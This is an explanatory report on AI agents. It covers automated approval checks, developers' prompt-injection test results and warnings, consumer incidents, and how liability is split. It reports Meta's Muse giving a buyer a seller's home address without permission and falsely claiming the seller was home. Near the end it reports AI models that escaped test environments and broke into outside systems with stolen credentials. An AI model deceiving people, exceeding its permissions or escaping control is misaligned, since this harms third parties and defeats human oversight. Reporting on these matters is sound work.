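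That balance may well be right for most people, because a check that wrongly blocked one action in twelve would drive many users back to bypassing all review. But a bank and a hobbyist would probably want different balances, and Anthropic chose one for everyone. It also had an interest in a product that rarely interrupts its users.

Developers have given outsiders some ways to examine their checks. OpenAI publishes Auto-review's code and its policy on what to block, and customers can rewrite parts of the policy. Anthropic also lets customers adjust its rules. It had outside organizations run several of its tests, but it commissioned that work and decided what to publish. Buyers would have better evidence if an independent body tested every developer's check on the same actions and reported the results whatever they were.

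### High-stakes changes

Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to the systems a business runs on, even though it argues that people are poor reviewers. The two positions can be consistent, because people may be much better at reading one important change closely than at answering the hundredth prompt of the day.

Some of Anthropic's customers use auto mode for some tasks and approve Claude's actions themselves for others. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, turns off auto mode when Claude is working on live systems and checks each step by hand. Zhou uses auto mode for all his own code but switches to manual approval when Claude reviews a colleague's work. At the health company Garner, Evan Magnussen set auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages, because he doesn't like Claude to act for him when he is "communicating with another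 person".

These are experienced engineers who know which of their tasks are risky. The advice is harder to follow for someone who doesn't realize that a routine task has become high-stakes. A manual prompt at least shows the user what is about to happen. In auto mode, a user who hasn't foreseen the danger depends on the automated check to detect it.

OpenAI is similarly cautious. Trębacz and colleagues reported that testers had found cases where Auto-review could be misled, and warned against treating it as a guarantee of security. They also didn't consider it a defense against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. When OpenAI runs always-on agents for its own staff, it combines Auto-review with sandboxes, separate identities for the agents, and monitoring of their actions.

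### What remains of human control

Automated checks change approval of important acts more than the other three parts of human control that Shavit and colleagues' proposals imply. Users can still keep approval for actions they name in advance. Claude Code applies a user's "deny" and "ask" rules before the automated check, so someone can require a prompt for every email and leave the rest to auto mode. This probably uses a person's attention better than a prompt for every command, but it only works for dangers the user has thought of, and only if the user finds the settings.

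Before auto mode existed, Zhou had started building a prototype that used a small model to approve routine actions, about 90% of the total, and sent anything sensitive to a person through Slack. Auto mode instead usually blocks a risky action and lets Claude try something else. Zhou's prototype kept people in charge of the difficult cases, but his overnight agent would have had to wait for someone to wake up.

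xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, has a partial answer to that problem. Its agents can also ask for approval during work that started without the user, such as a scheduled routine. If nobody answers within about ten minutes, the request expires and the action doesn't happen. The user may lose some work, but the agent doesn't treat silence as consent.

Users can still review what an agent did, but increasingly they do so afterwards, and even that review is becoming partly automatic. When OpenAI's security software flags unusual activity by Codex, an AI system first analyzes the record of requests, actions and approval decisions, and security staff then review its analysis. This lets a small team cover far more activity than it could read through itself, but it also lets the AI system influence what the staff notice.

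A user can still interrupt Claude Code or return to manual approval at any time. While the user is asleep, though, the work stops only if the software reaches a limit, such as three blocked actions in a row. A single serious mistake that the check allows would not trigger that limit.

Automated checks now make approval decisions that users used to make, but users still bear most of the responsibility. "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens," Kunsman told Vorwerck, explaining why he checks his most sensitive work by hand. Someone who leaves auto mode on may be just as responsible for an action they never saw.

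## Published warnings about errors and attacks

Users who no longer approve every action can still protect themselves by choosing which tasks to give an agent and which accounts and files it can reach. To choose well, they need to know what might go wrong, which developers mostly explain in launch posts, help pages and system cards.

Some of these warnings help people avoid harm. Others do little more than put on record that the developer mentioned a risk.

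### What makes a warning useful

A useful warning gives the user a reason to act differently and a way to do so, as in "This agent often misreads dates, so check calendar entries before you rely on them." The warning "AI can make mistakes" isn't useful because it applies equally to every task and gives the user nothing specific to do.

A warning is useful only if the user sees it before the agent starts work and the precaution it recommends leaves the agent worth using. Advice to check everything an agent does is specific enough to follow, but someone who followed it would save very little time.

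A warning that fails this test can still be worth publishing, because journalists, researchers and companies' security staff read system cards closely and may act on information that ordinary customers never see.

### Anthropic's advice on computer use

In its October 2024 launch post, Anthropic advised developers to start computer use with low-risk tasks. Developers could do this with little effort, for example by having Claude fill in a copy of a spreadsheet before giving it access to the original.

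Anthropic's companion post, *Developing a computer use model*, described mistakes Claude made while staff were recording demonstrations for the launch. In one, Claude accidentally clicked a button that stopped a long screen recording, losing all the footage. In another, it left a coding task to look at photos of Yellowstone National Park.

The post also explained that Claude saw the screen as a series of still screenshots, so it could miss a notification that appeared only briefly. A developer who knew this could avoid tasks that depended on such notifications.

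Anthropic's warning about prompt injection was less helpful. The company explained the attack and asked users to take "the relevant precautions", but didn't list them in the post. Developers could find more guidance in the sample software Anthropic supplied for running the feature. That was reasonable for programmers, who would probably look at the sample software anyway, but the same wording would do little to help an office worker.

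### What OpenAI measured before releasing Operator

In Operator's system card, OpenAI reported testing the model on 31 prompt injection scenarios, all of which had worked against some earlier version. The model was susceptible to 62% of them without safeguards and 47% with only written instructions to guard against the attacks. The final model was susceptible to 23%.

Even in January 2025, these results didn't measure how often a web page would hijack Operator in ordinary use. OpenAI had picked attacks that had already worked, and when staff reviewed the remaining failures by hand, they considered only one truly concerning. But a fixed set of old attacks can't show how a model will handle new ones, which OpenAI expected attackers to invent.

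The separate monitor that watched Operator's screen did better. It caught all but one of 77 attempts and wrongly flagged 46 of 13,704 ordinary screens. After testers found new attacks in one session, OpenAI updated the monitor and raised the share it caught from 79% to 99% in a day.

When the monitor paused a task, it warned the user about the page on the screen while they could still stop, which is much better timing than a warning in a launch post. But real attacks are probably rare. At the rate OpenAI measured, 100,000 ordinary screens would produce about 336 false alarms. If one screen in 100,000 contained a real attack, almost every warning would be false, and users might learn to dismiss them as they do permission prompts.

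### ChatGPT agent and data theft

Six months later, OpenAI published a comparison of ChatGPT agent with both versions of Operator. The table shows how often each model resisted attacks when it used a visual browser:

| Type of attack | Operator, GPT-4o version | Operator, o3 version | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant instructions on a page | 82% | 89% | 95% |
| Theft of data already in the conversation | 75% | 80% | 78% |
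| Theft of data the agent would first have to fetch | 58% | 75% | 67% |

ChatGPT agent was better than the o3 version of Operator at ignoring irrelevant instructions, but worse at resisting both kinds of data theft. Its resistance rate was 78% instead of 80% for one kind, and 67% instead of 75% for the other. OpenAI didn't report the number of cases, so the smaller difference may be due to chance. The larger one is more worrying, because attacks of that kind succeeded 33% of the time instead of 25% in a product that OpenAI was releasing to many more people.

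In principle, a customer could act on this figure by signing the agent in to an email account only when a task requires it. An agent that isn't signed in can't fetch anything from the account, so this would reduce what an attacker could steal. But the customer would have to find the figure in a table in the system card and work out this advice themselves.

OpenAI pointed out that it had tested only the model, without the product's other defenses. It also turned off ChatGPT's memory for the agent at launch, so that attackers couldn't steal information stored there. The whole product could therefore be safer than the model was in the tests.

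An agent could have weaknesses that a test of its model wouldn't reveal. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that a team from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests AI systems, found two security flaws in ChatGPT agent. Under certain circumstances, the flaws could have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites where they had logged in. The team's demonstration of the attack worked about half the time.

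OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. It could not have warned users about them before it knew they existed, and publishing the details before the fix would have helped attackers. A user's only protection was the general precaution of signing in to as few websites as possible during a session.

### Prompt injection in 2026

With automated checks on, Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents resisted all or nearly all of the attacks in the 2026 tests that Anthropic published. Those tests used different sets of attacks, so the results aren't directly comparable with the 2025 figures, and an agent handling email might not do as well.

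According to Xcelcor, OpenAI acknowledges that its protections against hidden instructions on web pages reduce the risk to users of dots but don't remove it. This is honest, but someone deciding whether to let a dot browse unfamiliar websites would also want to know roughly how often the protections fail.

Security specialists still take prompt injection seriously. At a conference in June 2026, Ariel Fogel, a researcher with OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of software security risks, called it an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). Two months later, *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reported that OWASP's latest list ranked it as the most dangerous threat to language models.

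The small number of known incidents is somewhat reassuring. Criminals may not have found these attacks worthwhile, or existing defenses may stop most of them. But the true number could be higher, because successful attacks can be hard to notice when the victim sees only that the agent finished its task.

### Microsoft's warning about Windows

Microsoft warned about prompt injection more bluntly than most developers. Its *Securing AI agents on Windows* (October 2025) described how malicious content in a document or app could override an agent's instructions and lead to data theft or malware installation. Microsoft used the same wording on a support page, *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025).

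The page covered a setting in Windows 11 that gave agents their own accounts and a separate workspace on the user's computer. An agent called Copilot Actions used this setting to click, type and scroll in the user's apps. Microsoft updated the page on November 17, as it gradually released the features to Windows Insiders, who volunteer to test early versions of Windows.

The warning then attracted much more attention. Windows Central's *Microsoft has issued an urgent warning to Windows 11 users* quoted the company's advice to "only enable this feature if you understand the security implications".

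Microsoft left the setting for its new Windows 11 AI agent off by default, so worried users didn't have to do anything. People who turned it on saw a warning when they needed it, during setup, according to PC Gamer's *Microsoft confirms that its new AI agent in Windows 11 hallucinates*.

The advice was less useful to people who wanted to try the feature. Microsoft asked them to understand the security implications, but described only what an attack could do, not how likely one was or how often the company's defenses worked. Most people couldn't make an informed guess about either, though a security engineer might.

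Only an administrator could turn the setting on, but doing so turned it on for every account on the computer. If a parent enabled it on a shared family computer, a teenager could start using an agent without having seen the warning shown during setup.

#### More control over files

At first, when a user turned on the setting, Windows let agents read and change files in six common folders, including Documents, Desktop and Pictures. Users could prevent this only by turning the whole setting off. This fell short of Microsoft's goal that users approve all requests for their data, unless turning on the setting counted as approving every later request.

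In its December 5 update, Microsoft said newer test versions of Windows asked for consent before an agent used the folders. The user could choose "always", "ask every time" or "never" for each agent. The choice seems to cover all six folders together, so a user may not be able to share Downloads while keeping Documents private. Still, users could now try an agent without giving it their files.

#### Whom the warning protects

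Privacy Guides' *Windows Announces “Experimental Agentic Features,” Admits Potential for Prompt Injection and Malware* (2025) credited Microsoft for its security work but argued that a computer would always be less secure with the feature than without it. That is probably true, although the same could be argued of email or a web browser. People accept those risks because the software is useful, and they would need to know roughly how large the risk is to make the same judgment about an agent.

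A more cynical interpretation is that Microsoft published the warning to protect itself. If an agent installs malware, the company can say it told users to understand the risk before turning on the setting. The sentence about security implications seems to fit this interpretation, since Microsoft expects knowledge that most users don't have and gives them few ways to get it.

Microsoft's other choices don't fit this interpretation as well. It turned the feature off by default and later added controls over files, which gave users real protection but probably meant fewer people tried the feature. A company that only wanted legal cover could have published the same warning and left the feature on.

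### OpenAI's warning about dots

When OpenAI launched dots in September 2026, it warned that a dot might misunderstand a request and "change the wrong file or share information you intended to keep private" (quoted in Wright, 2026, *With Dots, OpenAI Wants You to Stop Being Afraid*). A few months earlier, OpenAI's agents had broken into outside systems during tests.

This is more specific than a statement that dots make mistakes. A reader could respond by backing up important files or by not connecting an app that holds confidential client information.

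The precautions conflict with how OpenAI sells the product. Dots can connect with more than 4,000 apps, and OpenAI promotes them as assistants that learn more about a user's preferences as they work together. Leaving out an app makes a dot a little safer but also a little less useful. Most users have to decide whether a particular app is worth the risk, and the warning doesn't help them do that.

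OpenAI put the warning in a post about how it builds safety and privacy into dots. People already concerned about privacy are the most likely to read that post. The warning would probably be more useful on the screen where a user connects an app, especially if it described what could go wrong with that app. For example, OpenAI could warn users connecting an email account that a dot might send a private message to the wrong person.

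Xcelcor offers more practical advice for people who let a dot sign in to websites. It suggests checking which sites the dot may open, which password manager is connected, what the dot remembers, and whether OpenAI may use its work for training. Most people could do this in a few minutes. The first three checks limit what a mistaken or hijacked dot can reach.

### How few developers publish safety results

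Most developers publish nothing comparable to OpenAI's figures for their own agents. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, examined public information about 30 prominent agents as of December 31, 2025. From 95 candidates, they chose general-purpose products that were publicly available, could act with little supervision, and had many users or an important developer. Twelve were chat products, five were browser agents and 13 automated work inside companies.

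Their counts for the 30 agents were:

- Four had a system card about the agent itself: ChatGPT agent, Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.
- For 25, the researchers found no internal safety results.
- For 23, they found no information about testing by outside organizations.
- Nine had published scores on tests of what the agent could do.
- Eight had known security incidents or reported concerns, although the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* puts this at five.

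A developer may have run tests without publishing them, so these counts don't show that 25 agents went untested. Staufer and colleagues relied on public documents and correspondence, and ran no safety tests of their own. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, and only four of the 30 provided substantive comments. The counts also predate Muse and dots.

An unpublished test is of little help to a customer. A safety report on the underlying language model is not enough either, because much of an agent's behavior depends on its tools, memory and the rules its developer has set. The same model could be fairly safe in a chatbot but dangerous in an agent that can send email without asking the user.

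Staufer and colleagues rated Comet, a browser agent from the AI search company Perplexity, among the most autonomous agents in their sample. Security researchers had found several prompt injection vulnerabilities in Comet during 2025, and Perplexity had published research on defending against such attacks. But Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation of Comet itself. A customer could learn that prompt injection was a problem for browser agents, but not how well Comet resisted it.

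Publishing results puts developers at a disadvantage. Critics know that ChatGPT agent resisted one kind of data theft less often than its predecessor only because OpenAI published both figures. A company that publishes only a general warning avoids such comparisons, so a lack of bad results doesn't show that its agent is safer.

### Muse gives out a home address

One of the best-documented accidents with a consumer agent involved Meta's Muse. According to Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), which retells a Guardian report, Matt Robb listed a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace and activated Muse. When a buyer named Usman asked about the keyboard, Muse answered immediately, agreed on a price and gave him an address in Toronto.

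Usman arrived several hours later with his wife and daughter. Muse told him "yep I'm here!", but nobody came out, and he left after 20 minutes. An hour later, Muse sent an apology for having been "tied up". Robb hadn't known about any of this, and he first wrote to Usman himself a day later.

Robb, a consumer technology reviewer, said he had entered his address as the pickup location but had never allowed Muse to share it with buyers. Sood (2026) reported in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that Meta was investigating and that it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or acted on authorization it already had. Jumali (2026) reported in *Muse AI Meta Bagikan Alamat Rumah Pengguna, Ini yang Terjadi* that the incident began with a misinterpreted permission setting.

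It isn't clear whether Meta had warned users about this risk. A general warning that Muse might reveal private information probably wouldn't have helped Robb. He knew that Muse had his address, and a seller has to give a buyer an address at some point. He needed to know that Muse could send it without asking him. With a short notice next to the pickup field, he would have learned this as he filled it in, and he could have entered a public meeting place instead.

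Sataua (2026), in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house*, wrote that the incident raised questions about how much access agents should have. Limiting access would have solved only part of the problem, because no address-sharing setting would have stopped Muse from telling Usman that Robb was at home when he wasn't.

Usman thought he was talking to Robb the whole time, so a warning to Muse's users could not have helped him. Such warnings don't protect the people an agent contacts on a user's behalf unless the agent identifies itself as an AI. Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of disclosing this by default for 21 of the 30 agents they studied.

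### Leaked chats, listed files and deleted data

In October 2026, *Meta's Muse AI Agent Caught Leaking Users' Intimate Personal Information* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that Muse was exposing sensitive chat logs to the public and that people could see them without any hacking skills. OpenAI's warning about dots covers an agent that misunderstands a request, but users may also need to know whether strangers could read what they tell an agent. Muse's users could have limited the damage only by telling it less, which is hard with a product that Meta advertises as a personal assistant.

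In July 2026, *ChatGPT’s Mac App Update Made The AI Agent Provide An Entire List* (Sohail, 2026) described a Mac user's complaint that ChatGPT had listed the files on their computer without permission after an update. This is one person's account, and listing files doesn't damage them. But if it is accurate, the update changed what the agent did after the user had decided to trust it. The user would have needed a new warning with the update, because one given at installation would have come too early.

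Users have the best chance of protecting themselves against damaged or deleted files. In many of the cases collected in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the user had let the agent act without asking permission. Anthropic's advice to start with low-risk tasks covers this danger, but a user may not realize that a task is risky until the files are gone.

A backup protects users' files even from mistakes that neither the user nor the developer foresaw. It costs little and doesn't make the agent less useful. Developers could therefore replace some of their general warnings with a reminder to back up files before first letting an agent change them, and to keep the copy somewhere the agent can't reach.

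## Who is responsible for what an agent does

Warnings and backups prevent some harm. Developers use the terms customers accept at sign-up to try to settle who bears the loss when an agent does damage anyway.

### Causing harm, taking blame and being liable

People use "responsible" to mean three things. An agent causes a harm if the harm wouldn't have happened without its action. People blame someone when they think that person should have acted differently. A person or company is legally liable when a court can make them pay for a harm or change what they do.

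Someone can be to blame for what an agent does without being legally liable for it. Meta's agent Muse, for example, sent a buyer on a wasted trip to Matt Robb's house. Readers could blame Meta for how it designed Muse's permissions, or Robb for turning on an agent he didn't fully understand. But probably nobody is liable to the buyer, because courts rarely award damages for a wasted trip.

Software can't be liable for the harm it causes, because it owns nothing and the law doesn't treat it as a person. If neither the user nor the developer has to pay, the victim usually bears the loss.

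### What users agree to

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, include a section on dots and similar features. Users are "responsible for actions [these features] take and content they share" on the user's behalf. Users must also provide oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", including reviewing the agent's actions and messages. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, dates these duties to September 30, 2026, the day after OpenAI launched dots.

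Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service*, in effect since October 8, 2025, make users responsible for "all Actions" that Claude takes for them. Users also agree that they should not rely on an action without confirming its accuracy themselves. That check may come too late if, for example, Claude has already emailed the wrong person.

On the help page *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, Google calls its Chrome browser agent experimental and tells users they are "responsible for Gemini's actions during a task, including mistakes". The page lists "ordering something without your permission" among the possible mistakes, so Google holds users responsible even for purchases they did not authorize.

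A help page may not bind users as a contract does, but Google has put a similar clause in some of its business contracts. The *Gemini Enterprise for Customer Experience- Essentials Additional Terms of Service* make the customer "solely responsible" for supervising agents and for everything they do.

All three companies also limit what a user can recover from them. The table compares OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), Anthropic's consumer terms and Google's (2026) general terms for the United States. An indemnity here is a promise to cover the developer's costs when other people make claims against it.

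| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect from | January 1, 2026 | October 8, 2025 | July 30, 2026 |
| Promise of quality | None; "as is" | None; "as is" and "as available" | None; "as is" |
| Most a user can recover | $100 or 12 months' fees, whichever is more | $100 or six months' fees, whichever is more | $200 or 12 months' fees, whichever is more |
| Who owes the developer an indemnity | Businesses and organizations | All users | Businesses and organizations, for unlawful use or breaking the terms |

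Someone who has paid $20 a month for ChatGPT for a year could recover at most $240. A subscriber to Anthropic's $100-a-month Max plan could recover at most $600. Anthropic also disclaims liability for direct losses, so a court that enforced its terms literally might award the user nothing. Of the three companies, only Google states that its limits don't apply to gross negligence or deliberate misconduct.

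Soon after acquiring Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, Meta added a clause to the site's terms on responsibility for agents' actions. According to AIChief's *Moltbook's New AI Rules*, users are "solely responsible" for what their agents do, "whether they act autonomously or otherwise". *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions* (March 2026) reports that the clause also covers what an agent fails to do.

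Under its January 2025 general terms, Meta supplied its products "as is" and capped its liability at $100 or what the user had paid it over the past 12 months, whichever was more. Muse is free, so under a similar cap, Robb could recover at most $100.

#### Preview and beta features

OpenAI supplies preview and beta features "as-is" and excludes them from any indemnity it owes the customer. This changes very little for an individual subscriber, because OpenAI also supplies its finished products "as is".

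Business customers have more to lose from a preview label, because it removes OpenAI's usual agreement to cover some claims that a model's output infringes someone's intellectual property. That agreement never covered an agent that emails the wrong person. When a developer ends a preview, its customers may get a better product, but they don't gain a right to compensation for the agent's mistakes.

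### People who never agreed to the terms

A contract only binds the people who make it. OpenAI and its customer can agree on how to divide a loss between themselves, but they can't take away the rights of someone who receives an email from the customer's agent. Similarly, a landlord and tenant's agreement about who pays for a burst boiler doesn't remove any claim by the neighbor whose apartment it floods.

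When a user has agreed to indemnify the developer, an outsider can still sue the developer, which pays any award and then asks the user to repay it. Most individuals couldn't repay a very large award, so a developer remains exposed to large claims even when its terms put the whole loss on the user.

Some outsiders may have accepted terms too. The buyer who went to Robb's house found the keyboard on Facebook Marketplace, so he had presumably accepted Meta's general terms for Facebook users.

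Users can be responsible for their agents' actions under the terms of the services the agents visit, as well as under the agent developer's terms. For example, Unity, which makes software for developing video games, treats a breach of its terms by an AI agent using a customer's account as a breach by the customer.

### Laws that limit disclaimers

Developers acknowledge in their terms that the law may override some of these limits. For example, section 1668 of California's Civil Code has long prevented companies from using a contract to escape liability for their own fraud or deliberate harm. Most agent mistakes are neither, so newer laws may matter more.

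#### California's AB 316

Since January 1, 2026, California's AB 316 has prevented defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Air Canada made a similar argument about its chatbot and failed, even though no such law was in place.

Under AB 316, a developer can't defend itself in a California court by arguing that its agent acted on its own, but the law doesn't make anyone automatically liable. The person suing must still show, for example, that the defendant was careless and that the carelessness caused the loss. The defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was at fault. A developer could, for instance, argue that the user clicked "approve".

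#### US law on electronic agents

US laws on electronic commerce address whether an agent's purchase binds its user. Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that allows electronic agents to form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed their actions. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has a similar rule, provided the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

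An "electronic agent" in these laws is a tool, such as a program that reorders stock when supplies run low. The 1999 act assumes that such programs will stay within preset instructions, but it leaves courts to adapt the definition if programs one day act autonomously.

If an agent orders shoes in the wrong size, the shop can therefore probably hold the user to the order, whether or not the user approved it. The 1999 act lets people undo some mistakes they make when dealing with another party's program, such as a typing error that a shop's website gave them no chance to correct, but it doesn't clearly help someone whose own agent made the mistake. The shop's returns policy will often be more useful.

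#### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive limits disclaimers much more. It applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Manufacturers are liable for damage caused by a defect even if they weren't careless, and they can't exclude or limit that liability by contract.

According to the directive's recitals, which explain how to interpret its rules, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. A developer therefore couldn't defend a badly designed agent just by having warned users to expect mistakes. A court can still reduce compensation if the injured person was also at fault, so a careless approval could count against a user.

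Proving a defect in an AI system is hard for an outsider, but the directive makes it easier. A court can presume a defect if the developer fails to disclose relevant evidence, or if proof would be excessively difficult and a defect seems likely.

But the directive covers only some kinds of damage. People can claim for death, injury, damaged property and lost or corrupted data, except property they use only for work and data they use for work. If an agent deletes a family's photos and the family can't restore them from a backup for free, they may have a claim regardless of the terms they accepted. Companies can't claim at all, even if an agent deletes their sales records. The directive also doesn't cover cases where an agent reveals a secret without destroying any data.

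### A client's file goes to a stranger

Suppose a self-employed accountant in California uses an agent that costs $20 a month, under terms like OpenAI's. She asks it to email a tax file to a client. The agent attaches the right file but picks a similar address from an old email thread. The confirmation prompt shows the wrong address, she clicks "approve", and a stranger receives the client's income and bank details. The client then loses $20,000 to fraud.

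The client's easiest claim is against the accountant. She had a duty to keep the file confidential, and using software to send it doesn't end that duty. Her approval makes the claim easier to prove, because the wrong address was on her screen. She would probably be liable even without that approval, since letting an agent send clients' tax files unchecked is arguably careless. Under AB 316, she can't defend herself by arguing that the agent acted autonomously.

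The client can also sue the developer. The $240 cap doesn't apply, because the client never accepted the terms, but the client may struggle to find a legal basis for suing. US courts often refuse to award purely financial losses for negligence when the two sides have no contract, and they have not settled when software counts as a product.

The developer would probably also argue that the accountant's approval was the real cause of the loss. The client could reply that the developer should have expected careless approvals. Anthropic has published evidence that people rarely refuse dangerous requests. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reported that Meta's executives knew people might approve requests reflexively if Muse asked about every small action. Developers that discuss the problem openly help their customers, but they also make it harder to claim in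 court that they didn't expect careless approvals.

If the accountant compensates the client and tries to recover the money from the developer, the terms work against her because she has accepted responsibility for what the agent shares, taken the service "as is" and agreed to the cap. Under OpenAI's terms, she would also have to take her claim to arbitration or a small claims court, unless she had opted out of arbitration within 30 days.

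The accountant could bear the whole loss even if the client sues only the developer. In California, a person who suffers a financial loss can generally collect all of it from any one of the parties at fault. If the developer paid the $20,000, it could then demand the money from the accountant, because OpenAI's terms require businesses to indemnify it. She might be able to resist, since California courts tend to read indemnities narrowly when a company wants someone else to pay for its own negligence.

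The stranger has no obvious claim against anyone, but could be liable to the client if they use the file knowing it arrived by mistake.

In the EU, the client could also claim compensation under the General Data Protection Regulation, which covers damage, including distress, from unlawful handling of personal data. The client would probably claim from the accountant, because she decides how to use the data. The revised Product Liability Directive wouldn't help, since the leak didn't destroy or corrupt any data.

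#### If an automated check allowed the email

Now suppose the accountant never saw a prompt because an automated check allowed the email. Her position under the terms would be the same, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make users responsible for an agent's actions without distinguishing between those the user approved and those a check allowed.

The accountant would still owe the client confidentiality, so the client's claim against her would change little. But a court would look at different choices, such as whether she turned on the check herself, gave the agent access to every client's files, or could have required a prompt for each email.

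Replacing confirmation prompts with automated checks could weaken a developer's defense against outsiders, even though its terms still protect it from its own customers. The client's claim against the developer, for example, might become stronger, because the developer could no longer point to the accountant's click and its own system would have judged that the email was authorized. The client could also ask how often the check misses such mistakes.

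### The moral crumple zone

The accountant is in the position that the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), where people blame the nearest human operator for a failure that person had little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

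One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room led the operators to believe it was closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve. Many accounts of the accident nevertheless focused on the operators' errors.

Another is the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. When ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they rarely did. They stalled the plane, and all 228 people on board died.

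People who supervise agents can face both problems. Like the operators at Three Mile Island, they often depend on the system's own description of what it is doing, such as a confirmation prompt written by the agent. Like the pilots, they may have to take over suddenly after the system has worked well for a long time. If something goes wrong, the developer's records will show that a person clicked "approve", but not whether that person had a realistic chance of catching the mistake.

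Developers can reply that users have more choice than these operators did. The user picks the task, decides which accounts to connect and gets most of the benefit. The developer can't know which files are confidential or which of two similar addresses belongs to the client. The accountant could have sent the email herself in a minute. If developers had to cover every loss, they would probably refuse more tasks or raise prices, making careful users pay for the mistakes of careless ones.

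The reply is most convincing when the harm follows from something the user chose. If the accountant gives an agent access to her clients' files and asks it to "send everyone their documents", it is fair to hold her responsible for much of what happens. The reply is less convincing for prompt injection, which the developer can test for and defend against much better than she can.

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that whoever could avoid an accident most cheaply should bear its cost. By that standard, users should pay for harm caused by giving an agent vague instructions or access it doesn't need, and developers should pay for harm caused by faults in the agent. The current terms make users bear nearly all of the cost in both cases.

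US credit card law, by contrast, limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorized use to $50, which gives banks a strong reason to detect fraud. Developers could accept similar liability without waiting for a law. In an April 2026 comparison of AI companies' consumer terms, Loyal Agents noted that a company selling an agent can promise its customers more than the maker of the underlying model does. OpenAI could, for instance, refund any purchase a dot makes without asking. This would cost OpenAI little if dots almost always ask, as it designed them to.

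### The 2026 lawsuit and investigations

The main cases that authorities took up in 2026, California's lawsuit and the EU's planned investigations, concern break-ins that happened during developers' own tests. No customer had chosen a task or approved an action in those tests, so there was no user to blame.

OpenAI announced on July 21 that its AI had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The AI used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack.

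Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had also broken into outside organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Their instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic concluded in September that the models had ignored evidence that their environment was real.

#### California sues OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. He alleges that the company knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards, making it a "public nuisance" under state law. He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices he considers risky. Bonta considers the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026).

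Bonta also rejected the idea that people can "pass off the blame to machines" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). AB 316 rests on the same principle. In its public response, OpenAI didn't blame the machines. Its spokesperson told Boone that the lawsuit singled out OpenAI for a challenge every major AI lab had identified, and that the company had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

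OpenAI's terms of use offer it little protection in this case because California is enforcing its own laws, not suing as a customer. Bonta's claim that OpenAI's promises about safety and security were deceptive is the most relevant to customers. If he wins on it, developers may have to be more careful with assurances about control, even when they qualify those assurances elsewhere.

#### The EU's planned investigations

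In October, the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the break-ins. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes a Euronews report, the Commission's AI Office had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control".

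Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the European Commission planned formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) says the investigations could begin in December or be delayed until January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. It can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales for breaking the EU's AI Act.

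The Commission may have trouble applying the act to these incidents because the act exempts research. Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disputed whether the act covers them. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

#### The FTC's demands

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is looking into possible violations of consumer protection law, so its inquiry could affect customers more directly. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) that the agency had sought documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the agency also wanted testimony from Anthropic's executives.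 These demands for evidence don't mean that the agency has found a violation.

The FTC has long held that fine print can't correct a misleading advertisement. If it applied that rule to agents, a developer that advertised an agent as needing no supervision couldn't rely on terms that make users responsible for supervising it.

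## Whether an agent can work alone under a user's control

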